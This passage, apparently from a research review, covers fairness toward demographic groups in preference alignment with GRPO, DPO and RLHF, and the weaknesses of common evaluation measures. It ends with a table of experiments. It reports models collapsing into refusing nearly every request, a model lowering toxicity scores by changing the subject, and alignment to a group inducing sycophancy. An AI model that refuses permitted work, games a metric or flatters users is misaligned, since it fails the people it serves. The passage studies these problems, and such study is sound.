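Reinforcement learning has its own ways of neglecting a group. Wang and Peters work through the case in which each answer either passes or fails by a group's standards. Group Relative Policy Optimization divides rewards by their spread, and as a result the average strength of the training signal is proportional to

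$$\sqrt{\rho\,(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of answers that pass. A group with a pass rate of 10% gets only 60% of the signal that a group with a pass rate of 50% gets. At a pass rate of 2%, the figure is 28%. A minority with unusual tastes is likely to start with a low pass rate, so the algorithm learns least from the group that the model serves worst. (A group with a pass rate of 90% also gets 60%, but it has less to gain.)

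Policies can also collapse during training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes using Group Relative Policy Optimization to train models on different cultural values, with a language model as judge. Models trained on traditional values, or on values that put survival first, tended to end up refusing requests. When β was too low, some models answered "no" to almost every statement. The remedy was to tune β separately for each setting, so a developer who used one β for all groups might leave some of them with a useless model.

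### Common measures are weak stand-ins for fair treatment

Researchers calculate held-out loss and ranking accuracy on existing answers, so neither measure tests what a policy writes. A news app's policy could correctly rank short summaries above long ones for readers in a hurry and still give those readers medium-length summaries, which appeared in no pair in the data. Both measures also reflect the preferences of the people who labelled the data. Other users from the same group may want something else, especially if only a few of its members did the labelling.

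Multiple-choice tests are easy to run and score, but they leave out most of what users experience, such as the praise in a reference letter. The gap between the two routes almost disappeared when Swamy and colleagues cut summaries to two words, so a tie on the one-letter answers of GlobalOpinionQA would not rule out a difference in longer text.

Automatic toxicity scores have a similar weakness, because a model can lower them by changing the subject. Given a comment claiming that there was a jihadist in the White House, Reddy and colleagues' best model continued with a remark about a friend who used to serve in the US Army. The remark is harmless but would be no use to someone who wanted help with the topic.

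Judge models can assess longer text, but their preferences come from their own training, and they are not members of the groups in question. Their results are also usually averaged, and an average win rate can hide worse results for a minority, as overall accuracy did in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments.

Which method does better can depend on the scoring rule. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO on preferences drawn from demographic groups' answers, and measures flattery as well as fit with the group. When less flattery counted as better, supervised fine-tuning scored better on the social measures, because its answers had become much less validating and less indirect. The paper also counts such a shift as a side effect, because teaching a model a group's opinions had changed how it talks to people.

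A better test would use a standard that doesn't come from the training data. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) took a step towards this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They either chose annotators by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies, or kept all annotators and weighted each by their chance of being drawn. They then compared the trained models' behaviour with 75 principles supplied by a separate representative panel of Americans. Because such a panel represents the population as a whole, finding out how a model treats a particular group would still require researchers to have members of that group use the model and ask them how it treated them, ideally without telling them which method it was trained with.

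The table lists the main experiments on both kinds of fairness. The last column shows whether the team trained policies both with DPO or a variant of it and with reinforcement learning:

| | Model size | Groups | Source of the preferences | Measure | Both routes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1.4B–7B | 24 groups named in statements | Real people | Agreement with stereotypes | Yes |
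| Reddy and colleagues | 2.7B and 3B | Groups named in prompts | Mostly language models | BBQ, toxicity | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B–14B | Genders named in questions | Generated dialogues | BBQ | No, DPO only |
| Ferrara and colleagues (BA-DPO) | 0.5B and 8B | Gender and race suggested by names | Simulated people | Probability of each kind of name | No, DPO only |
| Choi and colleagues (FARO) | 1.5B–3.8B | Sociodemographic groups | Real people | BBQ, toxicity | No, reward models only |
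| Ramesh and colleagues (GR-IPO) | 2B | Five countries | Real survey answers | Loss and accuracy on held-out pairs | No, IPO only |
| Chidambaram and colleagues (EM-DPO) | 7B | Four countries | Simulated from survey answers | Accuracy on held-out pairs, regret | No, DPO only |
| Chakraborty and colleagues (MaxMin-RLHF) | 7B | Pairs of opposing tastes | Simulated by GPT-4 | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | No, RLHF only |
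| Shirali and colleagues | 8B | Three length preferences | Simulated people | Ranking of test pairs | No, DPO and a reward model |
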